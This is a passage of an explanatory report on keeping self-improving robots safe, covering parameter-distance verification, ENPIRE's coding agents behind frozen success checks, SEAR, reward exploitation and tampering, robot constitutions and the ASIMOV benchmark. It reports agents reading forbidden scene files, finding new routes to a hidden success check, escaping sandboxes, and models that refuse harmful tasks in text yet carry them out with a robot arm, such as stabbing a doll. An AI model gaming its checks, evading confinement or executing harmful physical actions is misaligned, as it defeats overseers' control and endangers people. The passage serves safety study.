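The update that produced the 3% gain moved the parameters about 19 times as far as the proven distance for a network of that size. The proven distance shrinks by a factor of 70 as the network grows from 240 to 17,408 parameters. A VLA can have billions of parameters, and these results give no reason to think that a useful update to one would stay within a proven distance.

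The comparison with the classifiers was also uneven, because they had to judge random changes about 30 times as large as those in the run where the distance check accepted everything. At the classifiers' scale, a typical change has a length of about 0.155, or 21 times the permitted distance. The check would accept fewer than one in a million such changes, which would make it very safe but almost useless. Choosing updates carefully can help, as the 3% gain shows, but accepting 500 out of 500 depends on proposing tiny changes.

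The theorem doesn't fully explain the classifiers' failure either. Any particular controller is either safe or unsafe, so the two groups don't overlap for a rule that uses all 240 parameters, and the theorem doesn't apply to such a rule. Several of the failed classifiers used all 240, and they more likely failed because 1,000 examples were too few to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe controllers. The distance check is also a yes-or-no rule. Its advantage is that it uses knowledge of how the robot's path responds to its parameters. That is a good reason to use such knowledge, but it doesn't establish a sharp divide between classification and verification.

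To go beyond the permitted distance, the system has to move to the best controller it has found, repeat the full safety check, estimate L again and draw a new boundary around that controller. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. Ten rounds raised the simulated robot's score by about 10%, but in the run Scrivens describes in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 because the quickest routes pass close to the obstacles. In the initial experiment, the safety check covered 100 pairs of starting points and targets. At two minutes per trial, a check of that size would take more than three hours on a physical arm.

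In one test of chaining, on a simulated two-jointed arm with obstacles in its workspace, the gate made errors that a valid proof would have ruled out. It accepted no unsafe updates in four of five runs, but in the fifth it accepted six in 400 checks, so either the margin or the estimate of L must have been wrong. In the tests on three standard simulated robots without added obstacles, "safe" meant that the average reward stayed above a threshold. Those results show that the robots kept performing adequately, but they are little evidence of whether the robots would hurt anyone.

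All of this depends on the initial safety check being right. Scrivens also applied the method to a language model, using a set of adversarial prompts as the check. With the same distance calculation, the model had no violations in 42 evaluations when the check used 10 prompts, but it failed 20 of 49 when the check used 50. So far these results come only from one author's preprints, and all the robot experiments were simulated, so an independent test on a small physical arm would add a great deal.

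### Proving what one network does for a range of inputs

Scrivens's distance check covers many similar networks in a fixed list of situations, whereas neural-network verification tools such as Reluplex, CROWN and α-β-CROWN try to prove a property of one finished network's output for every input within some range.

A common technique carries the range through the network layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might receive the distance to a person, which a sensor places between 0.45 and 0.55 m. The first unit subtracts 0.3 and passes on the result if it is positive, so its output lies between 0.15 and 0.25. The second unit doubles this to give the commanded speed, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s. This one calculation covers every reading in the range, which no number of trials could do. In larger networks, the calculated ranges tend to grow wider than the real ones, so a tool may fail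 to prove a limit that the network never exceeds.

This suits a small controller with a handful of sensor readings. With a VLA, even writing down the property to be proved is difficult. An engineer can require a safe output whenever each pixel changes by less than 1%, which covers slight camera noise. The more important requirement is that the arm move safely whenever the camera image contains a hand, but nobody has a formula that defines those images.

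Such a certificate also applies to only one version of the network, so engineers have to run the tool again after retraining. A proven limit on commanded speed depends on the same physical assumptions as a control barrier function, such as the assumption that the brakes are adequate.

### Who writes down what counts as harm

A proof covers only the property someone specified. In Scrivens's main experiment, a controller counted as unsafe if the robot's centre entered an obstacle, but a real robot's body would hit the obstacle before its centre reached it. The proof would have succeeded with or without the simple fix of adding the robot's radius to the obstacle's.

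Choosing the property to prove is partly an ethical decision. Someone has to decide whether a bruise counts as harm or only a fracture does, and whether frightening a child counts. They also choose the situations on the list. If all 100 involve adults walking through an uncluttered kitchen, the proof guarantees nothing for a wheelchair user, whose hands and head are at a different height. This unfairness can be unintentional. As with safety filters, no formula covers lost jobs or emotional attachment.

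A proof can help settle who is responsible for an accident because it makes the assumptions explicit. If an arm hits someone after a verified update, an investigator can check the margin, the sensitivity, the list of situations and the braking rate, and ask who supplied the one that was wrong. This works only if the maker publishes the assumptions. An owner who is told only that an update is "proven safe" cannot know that the proof stopped applying when they fitted a longer gripper.

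## Coding agents that retrain robots behind fixed checks: ENPIRE

People wrote the training software for most of the robots described so far, but in ENPIRE, coding agents rewrite it. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. In the *ENPIRE* paper, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (June 2026), from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, gave such agents real robot arms to experiment on. People help build the checks that judge each experiment and then freeze them, so the agents can change how a robot learns but not how its success is measured.

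### Building the checks with people

Before any learning starts, the agents write three pieces of software for each task. People assess the results and ask for changes.

- Motion limits keep the arms within a range of positions and movements that is just large enough for the task. An attempt that breaks a limit counts as a failure, and the robot resets.
- The automatic reset puts everything back for the next attempt. For pin insertion, it also picks up a pin and holds it above the hole, so the policy practises only the hardest part.
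- The success check gives each attempt a 1 or a 0.

People first record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and state how accurate and how fast the success check must be. The agents then write the check as a program and improve it by testing it on those recordings. Their check for pins combines the camera's view of the pin, the height of the gripper and the force on it. Their check for zip ties uses two cameras, because a strap can look threaded from one side when it is not.

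People do this work once per task. The finished software becomes what Xiao and colleagues call "immutable interfaces", which the agents can use but not edit.

### Experimenting without people

Each agent then receives a goal: "Achieve a 100% success rate over each window of 50 consecutive episodes." The agent reads research papers, picks an idea, rewrites the training code, trains a policy, runs it on the arms and studies the videos and logs. The agents tried imitating demonstrations, reinforcement learning and mixtures of the two. In one pin-insertion run, the most notable gain (10.8 percentage points) came from a change to reinforcement learning that keeps the policy close to the demonstrated behaviour.

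The laboratory has eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a computer and its own agent. The agents share their work through Git, a system that stores successive versions of files, and they copy or merge each other's training recipes without asking anyone's permission.

Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. The real-world tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), inserting pins into holes 4 mm wide, seating a graphics processor in its slot, and cutting a zip tie with scissors.

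All three agents solved Push-T in simulation by writing fixed strategies in code, without training a network. On the real robot, two of the three failed with this approach. Friction and the block's movement vary between trials and machines, so a strategy that worked once might not work again. The team then encouraged the agents to combine coded strategies with trained networks.

More robots made the search faster. With eight stations instead of one, the agents reached a near-perfect success rate on pin insertion in about 40 minutes rather than more than 1.5 hours, and the time for Push-T fell from about five hours to two. But eight stations running for 40 minutes use more than five station-hours, so the faster search on pin insertion took about three times as much equipment time. Agents in the larger team also spent more of their time reading each other's work and less of it moving the robots.

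### What a 99% success rate means here

The main result is a success rate of 99% on tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. A rollout counts as a success if the robot completes the task at any point, and the robot may retry up to eight times. Xiao and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a useful robot should recover from its mistakes, and that retries are not independent attempts because the policy acts after seeing what went wrong.

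That is a fair measure of usefulness, but it reveals little about any single attempt. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded only 40% of the time would still complete the task in 99% of rollouts, because

1 − 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.99

for one attempt and eight retries. On average, it would fail about 1.5 times before each success. A missed pin hole does no harm, but nobody wants a robot to need several attempts at pouring hot coffee.

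The goal of 50 successes in a row has a different weakness. A policy with a true success rate of 95% produces such a streak after about 240 attempts on average, so an agent that keeps trying will eventually get one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, found direct evidence that a streak of successes can overstate how reliable a robot program is. SEAR is a test system from Luma AI in which language-model agents write robot programs, try them out and save what works. On a real two-armed robot, practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row, and six runs reached that point. An operator then set up ten new scenes for each finished program. Only one of the six programs succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four.

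The practice scenes had come from the agents' own reset routines, which rarely produced difficult ones. In a task of spelling a word with lettered blocks, one agent's routine never left a letter more than 0.48 m from an arm. The agent had also put the arm's maximum reach at 0.49 m, although tilting the gripper would have extended it to 0.56 m. Two of the operator's scenes had letters beyond the agent's 0.49 m limit, and the program failed on both.

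Agents wrote ENPIRE's reset routines too, but people reviewed them, and some of the routines are designed to vary the starting positions. This makes the same failure less likely. A better test would have an operator set up scenes without consulting the agents.

### Errors in the success checks

These figures mean little if the success check is wrong, and Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the finished checks made mistakes on the real robots. Their appendix does test SAM3, the tool that the zip-tie check uses to outline a named object in an image. In simulated kitchens, SAM3 outlined the right object in 10 of 20 cases at low resolution, 14 of 20 at higher resolution, and 17 of 20 when the agents reworded the requests. These results are a good reason to measure the error rate of the zip-tie check itself, which could be lower because a zip tie in front of a fixed camera may well be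 easier to find than a sugar cube on a kitchen counter.

The team set aside labelled images for testing the zip-tie check. The agent could not train on them or change how the software calculated the score, but it was allowed to study failures. If those failures came from the test images, the measured accuracy is probably too high, because the agent could adjust the check until it handled those cases.

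Retries increase the chance that a faulty check will record a false success. Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of attempts, and the check passes every success but also 5% of failures. Each attempt then has a 40% chance of ending the rollout with a real success and a 3% chance of ending it with a false one. With up to nine attempts, the software would record a success in about 99% of rollouts, but in about 7% of them the task would not be done.

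Adding robots would not expose the error either. All eight stations use the same check, so they would all make the same mistake.

### Three ways for a score to mislead

A score can be wrong because of a measurement error, because training exploits a flawed goal, or because something tampers with the evaluation. These problems need different remedies, but people often confuse them.

A check can be wrong through honest error, even when no agent is optimizing against it. In SEAR, for example, the agent had no outside judge and had to write its own check of whether an object had reached the right place. That check was wrong on 91% of the 699 later attempts it passed. The agent had tuned it on sixteen attempts, only three of which were failures, and in all three nothing had moved. The tuning therefore included no case in which an object moved but ended up in the wrong place.

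The check also controlled when each attempt stopped, so 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp. The agent then saved the check's result in its notes as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The agent gained nothing from the error, since the run ended with a low score.

Three failures were far too few, because a check that catches all three could still miss up to 63% of failures, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, engineers would need about 59 failures, all caught and as varied as those the robot will produce later. Wang and colleagues recommend never using a check written by an agent to determine when practice stops unless an independent check confirms it.

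Exploitation of a flawed goal is different, because here training actively finds the errors. Nobody breaks any rules, but the policy learns whatever scores well, including behaviour that does not do the job. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, observed this when they trained policies inside a learned world model. They rewarded each step by the increase in predicted progress:

reward = p(next moment) − p(this moment)

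where p is a network's estimate of how much of the task is complete. Suppose the world model places the edge of a towel a few millimetres too close to the gripper. A grasp that would close on air in reality then succeeds in the model and earns the full reward, so further training makes that grasp more likely. This is how imagined reward could rise while real success fell, though Yin and colleagues do not give the size of the fall.

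The world model had looked trustworthy beforehand because its predicted success rates for 18 policies closely followed the real ones, with a correlation of 0.88 out of a possible 1. But none of those policies had trained inside the model. An evaluator that ranks ordinary policies well may still fail on a policy trained against it, because training exploits the evaluator's errors.

Exploitation does not always ruin a policy. In several runs with weaker world models, policies learned movements that made no sense in reality but still often worked well on the robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the situations that would trigger those movements never arose there. They advise continuing to test on the real robot and stopping training when those results get worse. ENPIRE already runs its trials on real arms, which removes world-model errors but not errors in the success check. A policy could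 learn to wedge a pin at an angle that the check accepts as inserted.

In reward tampering, a system changes the process that produces its score instead of improving the outcome the score is supposed to measure. An agent might loosen the threshold for "inserted", replace a camera image or edit the recorded result. A better definition of success would not prevent this, because the agent could change that too. The remedy is to deny the agent access to the scoring process. Xiao and colleagues report no tampering in ENPIRE, but they also don't describe testing whether an agent could do it.

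### Testing the protection

SEAR comes closer to a fully protected evaluation than ENPIRE. In its simulated tests, each agent works in an isolated software environment. When time is up, the software freezes the agent's program and passes it to a separate judge. The judge holds the test scenes and grading rules, and it ignores any success the program itself reports.

Agents still found gaps. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 read the simulator's scene files in 1,533 of 1,743 runs on the hardest set of tasks. The rules allowed this, but the files contain information about objects that a real robot could not look up before touching them. Notes saved from earlier tasks also included hidden instructions, one of them word for word. In a pilot they later dropped, the researchers tried to hide the simulator's success check from the agents. After they blocked one route to it, agents based on two different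 models found another within a single session.

The judge graded with its own copy of the check, so agents could not alter their grades by reaching the original, but reading the scene files did help them. These gaps show why Wang and colleagues want people to test such protection by trying to break it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had escaped that year from software tests meant to isolate them, so a frozen check also needs enforced access limits.

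ENPIRE's agents work inside a sandbox, an environment meant to confine them to one code repository, but they can run commands there without asking permission and have unrestricted access to the internet. The software that sends commands to the arms runs on the same computer as the agent. Moving the success check and the motion limits to a separate machine, which the agent can query but not log in to, would make the freeze much harder for the agent to break. Engineers could also detect changed files by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the files' contents. Wang and colleagues did this on their robots to confirm that every station ran the same software.

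A frozen check can go out of date. In SEAR's simulations, programs that agents had written for one camera position succeeded only 9% of the time after the camera moved, compared with 90% under faults that left the camera in place. A success check that converts positions in an image into positions on a table would have the same weakness. If someone bumps the camera, the check could start failing good attempts or passing bad ones, and the agents would then train on those incorrect results.

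Somebody therefore has to be able to unlock, repair, retest and refreeze the check, and it should not be the agent being checked. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the evaluation also be expanded from outside the system as the robot takes on new tasks. Old and new scores are then not comparable, so engineers must either retest the robot's earlier versions or keep some tests unchanged throughout.

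### Who may propose, judge, adopt and run a change

Separation of authority means no single person or program can take a change all the way from an idea to a moving robot. Companies use the same principle when they stop one employee from both requesting and approving a payment. For a self-improving robot, there are four steps to separate.

| Step | Who does it in ENPIRE | A stricter arrangement | What the record should contain |
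|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A coding agent rewrites the training code | The same agent, in its own copy of the code | The change, the reason for it and the data it used |
| Judge | A frozen check that agents wrote and people reviewed | A check on a separate machine, with people reviewing a sample of its verdicts | The version of the check, each verdict and the video behind it |
| Adopt | Agents copy and merge recipes that raise the success rate | A named person, or a statistical gate that a named person has set | The evidence, the decision and who made it |
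| Run | The same agent starts the robot | A controller that accepts only adopted versions | Which version ran at what time, its commands and any stops |

Judging is the only one of ENPIRE's four steps that the agent does not carry out itself, but agents wrote the software that does the judging. The agents' shared starting code is also less well protected than the checks. The prompt tells each agent not to change that code directly, but an agent might ignore the instruction. Setting the Git server to refuse such changes would enforce the rule better.

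A person cannot reasonably approve every experiment. In the record of one pin-insertion run, the ideas are numbered up to at least 76, and waiting for approval each time would remove most of the speed that makes the method worthwhile. A more practical arrangement would let agents test freely inside an enclosed laboratory and require a person's approval before a policy leaves it. Any change to the motion limits or the success check would also need a person's approval, since every later result depends on them.

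ENPIRE's records are a good start. Git tracks which agent changed which line and when, and the software saves each rollout in its own folder, so an investigator can connect a result to the change behind it. But someone with enough access can rewrite the Git history, so a copy should be kept where the agents cannot reach it. The team also clears old trial data and logs from the workspace before a new session. When the agents moved on from pins to graphics processors, they received only a written summary of what they had learned. This keeps the experiments separate, but unless someone archives the original data and logs, an investigator could not check whether the summary was right.

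Checking inherited notes matters because they can greatly improve an agent's performance or make it worse. In SEAR, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 47% of the hardest simulated tasks with no saved skills or notes, 42% with its own, and 61% with those of an agent built on Opus 5. Wang and colleagues therefore want each saved lesson to include a record of where it came from so that someone can retest it.

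### From the laboratory to a room with people in it

ENPIRE supports human authority better than a system that writes its own goals would. People choose the task, decide what counts as success and approve the limits before the agents start. After that, nothing in the design requires anyone to look at a change before it moves an arm. The records would help to establish who was responsible for an accident, by showing whether an agent's training code, a faulty check or a person's approval caused it. (The law may assign responsibility differently.)

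ENPIRE's physical limits would not protect people in a home from bodily harm. Xiao and colleagues cap the grip force so that a bad contact ends in a stall, which they say protects the gripper, the parts and the fixtures while the robots work unattended. Because the cap applies only to the gripper, it does not limit how hard a moving arm hits someone. Limiting where the arm may go does not help a person who leans into that space.

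The response to a broken limit is also wrong for a room with people in it. In the laboratory, the attempt fails and the robot immediately resets the scene, so the arms start moving again just after something unexpected has happened. Near a person, they should stop and wait, especially since one of the tasks involves scissors. A household version would need a safety filter that tracks people, runs outside the agents' control and stays in place however the agents change the policy.

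ENPIRE also most directly affects the work of robotics engineers and operators, rather than that of the packers or cleaners whose tasks the robot might learn. Many earlier methods need operators to correct the robot and engineers to adjust the training. ENPIRE reduces both to a one-time effort for each task, and on pin insertion it reached a 100% success rate sooner than a leading human-in-the-loop method.

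Privacy would become a much bigger problem in a home. The agents study video of every attempt and have an open internet connection, which is acceptable when the cameras film pins. In a kitchen, unsupervised software would have recordings of a family and a way to send them elsewhere. Cutting the connection would fix this, but the agents would also lose access to the research papers they draw ideas from.

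## Safety rules written in ordinary language: Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

In ENPIRE, people chose every task that the robots practised. In AutoRT, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots that collected their own training data. A model that suggests objects to pick up from a kitchen counter will eventually suggest a knife, and limits on speed or distance do not determine whether a robot should practise with a knife at all. AutoRT therefore screened the proposals against rules written in English.

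*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a robot constitution. AutoRT's constitution had safety rules and embodiment rules, which concern what the robot's body can do. For example, a one-armed robot should turn down a task that takes two arms. The language model checked its own proposals against these rules. This kind of self-review can catch a careless proposal, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake about what an object is, because a model that mistakes bleach for lemonade when it proposes a task will probably do so again when it reviews the task.

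People wrote AutoRT's rules by hand. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, argue that such a list will miss many rare situations in which a robot could do harm. They use "semantic safety" to mean common-sense limits that depend on what things are as well as where they are. For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Nobody can list all of these limits, so the team had AI models generate both the rules and the questions for testing them.

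### Building ASIMOV from photographs and injury reports

The test questions form a benchmark called ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. A typical question describes a situation, gives an instruction and asks whether the instruction is undesirable. For the largest set with pictures, the team used this procedure:

1. They took ordinary frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
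2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that reads text and images, suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator then made the change.
3. Gemini wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Cutting a table leg with a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler.
4. In the same pass, it wrote rules that would prevent the bad actions.

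A second set of scenarios is based on real injuries. The team used 338,265 cases from 2023, taken from a national database of reports from about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments. In one case, a mother mistakenly gave her ten-year-old a teaspoon of synthetic dye instead of the liquid she intended. Gemini turned such reports into scenarios, each with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. Many are about what a person should do, as when a man slices carrots without the guard on his slicer. They test a model's knowledge of injuries, which a household robot needs, but not its ability to control an arm.

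Models could often answer the generated picture questions without the picture, so the team also collected questions by hand whose answers depend on the picture, such as whether to place paper or a finger "under this". Another set covers ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

The collection has about 514,000 situations and 2.9 million instructions. People judged only 1,140 of those instructions, all in the evaluation set.

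### From a chainsaw to a constitution

A rule generated from one scene is narrow. For example, the chainsaw picture produced a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being, which is sound but rarely applies in a kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues tried several ways of combining thousands of such rules. The most successful method considered the rules one at a time and added each to the constitution only if it was not already covered and created no ethical conflict. One constitution made this way requires the robot to respect people's privacy and property, get consent before acting, and seek guidance in unfamiliar situations.

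In a process called auto-amending, a language model then invents a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, if the rule is "never store cleaning products beside food", the model might describe a home where the only cupboard with a child lock already contains juice, and add an exception for cases where every other place is within a child's reach.

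For one generated constitution, auto-amending raised agreement with human judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%. The rules also became longer and more general. A general rule such as "minimise harm" applies to more cases, but it leaves the model to work out what would cause harm. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that very short, general constitutions depend more on the underlying model being well intentioned. They also depend on its knowledge, because a model needs to know what bleach does to avoid harming someone with it.

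### What 84.3% measures

The best result on ASIMOV was 84.3% agreement with human labels, higher than the models achieved without a constitution or with one written by people. The team gave a model the constitution, the situation and the instruction, and asked if the instruction violated the constitution. They counted a "yes" as "undesirable" and calculated the share of answers that matched the human labels.

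The 84.3% is therefore a score for answering questions, and a robot with that score will not necessarily behave safely that often. The score also counts a needless refusal and a missed hazard as the same kind of error. Suppose that people consider half of 100 instructions undesirable and the model gets 16 wrong. The robot would accept none of the undesirable instructions if all 16 errors were needless refusals, but about a third of them if all 16 were missed hazards.

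The mix of questions also matters, because hazards are far more common in ASIMOV than in ordinary life. Suppose 1 household instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check is right 84.3% of the time about both dangerous and harmless instructions. In every 1,000 instructions, it will wrongly refuse about 157 harmless ones, and it will still miss the dangerous one about one time in six. Most owners would switch off a check that refused so many harmless instructions. For comparison, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a calculation about detectors that stop a robot when an attempt is going wrong. Even with an ideal detector, the unnecessary resets outweigh the savings from stopping early once the false alarm rate exceeds 2.0% to 3.3%.

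The 84.3% is also the highest score among many constitutions, so luck may have contributed to it. The labels record desirability, which is broader than safety because it includes people's preferences. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research and not for robots that need safety guarantees.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and ASIMOV-Agentic

Google announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. One of its models, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a vision-language model that talks to people, plans the steps and checks progress. It sends each step, such as "pick up the bottle", to a vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves the robot. The steps are sent as tool calls, which are requests to other software, and this gives the system an obvious point at which to refuse a step before the arm moves.

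*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for this kind of planner. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts if a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tests are much closer to a working robot's decisions than the original ASIMOV questions, but the announcement gives no scores.

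A planner has no reason to ask for information unless it notices that the information is missing, and results from elsewhere suggest that noticing this is hard. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports a test called AbstainEQA, in which some questions cannot be answered from what the model has observed. The best frontier model recognised 43% of these questions, compared with 91% for people.

Google also claims progress on making robots stop near people. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and automatically resumes once the area is clear. Resuming should be tested as much as stopping, because a person who has bent down behind a counter may be out of the camera's view but still in the area.

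For the previous generation, Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* described the same kind of stop as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The two announcements of version 2 omit that warning, though Google does not claim that the stop is now certified. Parada calls the ability a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. But in the model card, published the same day as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read literally, that excludes much of what a robot would do in a kitchen.

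A language model is an odd choice for enforcing a distance limit. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) points out that a simple monitor can easily enforce a fixed threshold, such as halting when a person is within half a metre, whereas a language model may refuse safe actions or leave too small a margin. Engineers should leave the distance limit to a separate certified stopping function and use the language model for hazards that a distance sensor cannot recognise.

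Google has since released Gemini Robotics 2.5 to partners. According to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company says this version raised the share of tasks completed safely near people by 43%, which could mean a rise from 30% to 43% or from 60% to 86%.

### Bleach beside the fruit juice

Suppose a household robot has every layer of protection described so far, and someone holds up a bottle of bleach and tells it, "Put this on the shelf next to the apple juice."

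| Layer | What it examines | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Text guard | The words of the instruction | It finds nothing harmful and passes the instruction on |
| Constitution check by the planner | The words, the camera image, the context and the rules | It refuses only if the model recognises bleach and foresees the mix-up |
| VLA | The image and the planner's request | It moves the bottle |
| Safety filter | Distance, speed and force | It changes nothing, because the arm never comes close to anyone |
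| Success check | The bottle's final position | It records a success |

The harm comes hours later, when a child or someone with poor eyesight pours a drink. By then the robot may be docked in another room. A distance limit cannot prevent this, even if engineers prove that the robot always obeys it, because the danger depends on what the bottle contains and who opens the cupboard.

Only the constitution check might catch the problem. It might do well if the label faces the camera, since poisoning is among the leading injuries in the hospital data used to build ASIMOV. It will do worse if somebody has poured the bleach into an unmarked bottle. A useful rule for that case is that the robot should ask before storing any liquid it cannot identify. To follow this rule, the robot has to recognize when it doesn't know something, which is the ability AbstainEQA tests.

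The other layers cannot make up for a wrong verdict. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested three text guards, programs that screen instructions for harm. The guards caught nearly every blunt request but few of the subtler ones, even where human annotators recognised the harmful intent in most of them. The VLAs in that study could not refuse, because they output only actions.

In a self-improving robot, the mistake can also spread, because the success check accepts this attempt as a good example for training the next policy.

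### Refusing in text and obeying with an arm

Even a model that recognises a hazard may still carry out the task. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested this with RoboHarm, a set of five harmful tasks for a two-armed robot. In the one openly violent task, the robot is told to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which is a doll. The other four sound mundane but can become dangerous, such as putting a pressurised can on a burner.

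The researchers gave the same instructions to seven frontier models and changed only how each model responded. The models refused 73% of the instructions when they answered in text, but 19% when they saw camera images and commanded the gripper's position in a simulation. Six of the models then ran 864 trials on a real robot, where refusals fell similarly, from 72% in text to 18% with the gripper, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*. Two models that had refused 76% and 100% of requests in text refused none in their 201 trials on the real robot.

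Part of the drop may come from failure to recognise hazards rather than from obedience, since a model that mistakes a pressurised can for a soup tin has no reason to refuse to heat it. Poor recognition doesn't explain the doll results very well. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions on the real robot and carried out 60, including 17 of 20 attempts to stab the doll.

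The same paper offers the harness that connects the model to the arm as an explanation. Every call to the model returns one more movement towards the user's goal. The model can give up on a goal that it cannot achieve, but it has no way to refuse one that it should not pursue. The safety checks only trim movements that are too fast or out of bounds, so they would not stop the arm from slowly lowering a knife into a basket of toys.

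These results make ASIMOV scores weaker evidence of safety. The benchmark's questions are in text, where models refuse most readily, so a model could score high and still refuse almost nothing when controlling the arm. The results also strengthen the case for a separate check between the planner and the motors. Sermanet and colleagues proposed, but had not built, a "safety brain", a physically independent module that would check each instruction against the constitution and block it if necessary. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* adds an optional check of this kind to the control loop. Such a check still relies on its cameras, so a person who can feed it false images can get around it.

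### When the model that reads the rules changes

A robot constitution protects people through the model that applies it, so retraining that model may change the protection even though the text stays the same.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* provides the most direct evidence. It uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a network's internal signals. In the original language and vision-language models, the probe separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. After robot training, it separated them much less well, most of all when the harm was only implied, as in the bleach instruction. This does not prove that robot training erases the knowledge, which may still be in the network in a form that a simple classifier can't read. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model's earlier safety scores still apply.

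Engineers can avoid part of the problem by giving the rules to a separate model that the robot's learning doesn't change. Gemini Robotics 2 has roughly the right structure for this, because its planner and its VLA are separate. Google says the on-device version of the VLA can adapt to a new two-armed body with fewer than 200 examples. If the planner stays frozen during this adaptation, its verdicts on a given image and instruction should stay about the same.

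However, the same approved instruction may lead to a different result once the robot learns a new policy. Suppose the planner approves "put the bottle away" because the old policy always put bottles under the sink. The new policy has learned from the household's habits that bottles go with other bottles. When the planner approves the same instruction again, the robot puts a bottle of bleach beside the juice. The check therefore has to cover where the object will go as well as what the person asked for.

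The planner will also change over time, and Google has already replaced ER 1.6 with ER 2. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a shared constitution helps here because it gives different models the same standard. They also tested a harsher change than an ordinary update, telling a model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. Long, detailed constitutions held up better than short ones. That is encouraging, but a model given that prompt can still recognise bleach. If retraining has damaged that ability, a longer list of rules may not help.

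Reinforcement learning will also make a robot refuse less often, however good the rule behind its refusals, if the software records justified refusals as failed attempts. To prevent this, someone has to label those refusals as successes.

After every update, engineers should therefore give the old and new systems the same hazardous instructions and compare their responses case by case, as they would to detect a lost skill. ASIMOV cannot serve as a protected evaluation because its questions are public. Some trials should use the real arm, with water in the bleach bottle.

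### Whose judgment counts as correct

A constitution is the only safeguard so far that an owner without engineering training can read and edit. This strengthens human authority over the machine, and it also raises the question of which people should have that authority. Sermanet and colleagues reject a universal constitution because laws and customs differ. Workplaces differ too: a factory may need its robots to freeze whenever someone is near, while a hospital needs them to work beside patients. Sermanet and colleagues also insist that people review the rules before a robot uses them.

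The buyer of a home robot will usually be the one who edits its rules, but those rules also affect other people in the home, such as a child, a lodger or a paid carer. One of the generated constitutions tells the robot to follow instructions carefully and to respect the privacy and property of others. If a man tells the robot to fetch his partner's phone, these rules conflict, and the model's output determines whose wishes take priority.

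The test has the same problem. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that desirability is subjective, and they used a human vote to label the picture questions. Suppose eight people in ten don't mind a robot entering a bedroom without warning, and two find it deeply offensive. The label will be "acceptable", and a model that always agrees with the labels will offend the other two. The hospital data also has gaps, because it covers only American emergency departments and leaves out people who were humiliated or refused help.

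A fair rule can also lead to unfair treatment when applying it depends on the model's inferences about a person. Suppose a rule forbids the robot from handing sharp objects to anyone who might hurt themselves. The robot might then refuse a kitchen knife to an adult with a speech impairment but give one to a stranger who sounds confident. Someone who relies on the robot to cook could go without dinner because of a needless refusal, which an accuracy score would count as only one error among many.

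An agreement rate averaged over everyone would not reveal this, just as an average success rate can hide how badly a robot serves speakers with one accent. The direct test is to keep the scene and the instruction the same, change only the description of the person, and count how often the verdict changes. This would take little work with ASIMOV's injury questions, many of which already state an age and a sex. People would have to decide which differences are justified, because a robot should treat a request for bleach from a four-year-old differently from the same request from her grandmother.

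Constitutions help somewhat in assigning responsibility for harm. In the tests by Sermanet and colleagues, the model could cite the rule behind its verdict and propose a safer instruction, which gives an investigator a place to start. But the model generates this explanation as text, which may not reflect the real cause of its decision. Investigators would also need the exact model version, the constitution in force at the time and the camera image. The newest system, Gemini Robotics 2.5, raises a further privacy concern. It runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, so a household that wants its robot to recognise bleach may have to send pictures of its kitchen to Google.

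## Stopping a robot that learns, and one that falls when switched off

If a language model misreads the label on a bottle, or a safety filter uses the wrong gripper length, somebody nearby may have to stop the robot. Engineers worked out long ago how to stop an arm bolted to a workbench. A humanoid is harder to stop safely because it may fall on someone when it loses power. Any robot that learns is also harder to stop, because training can teach it to avoid interruption.

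### How an emergency stop works

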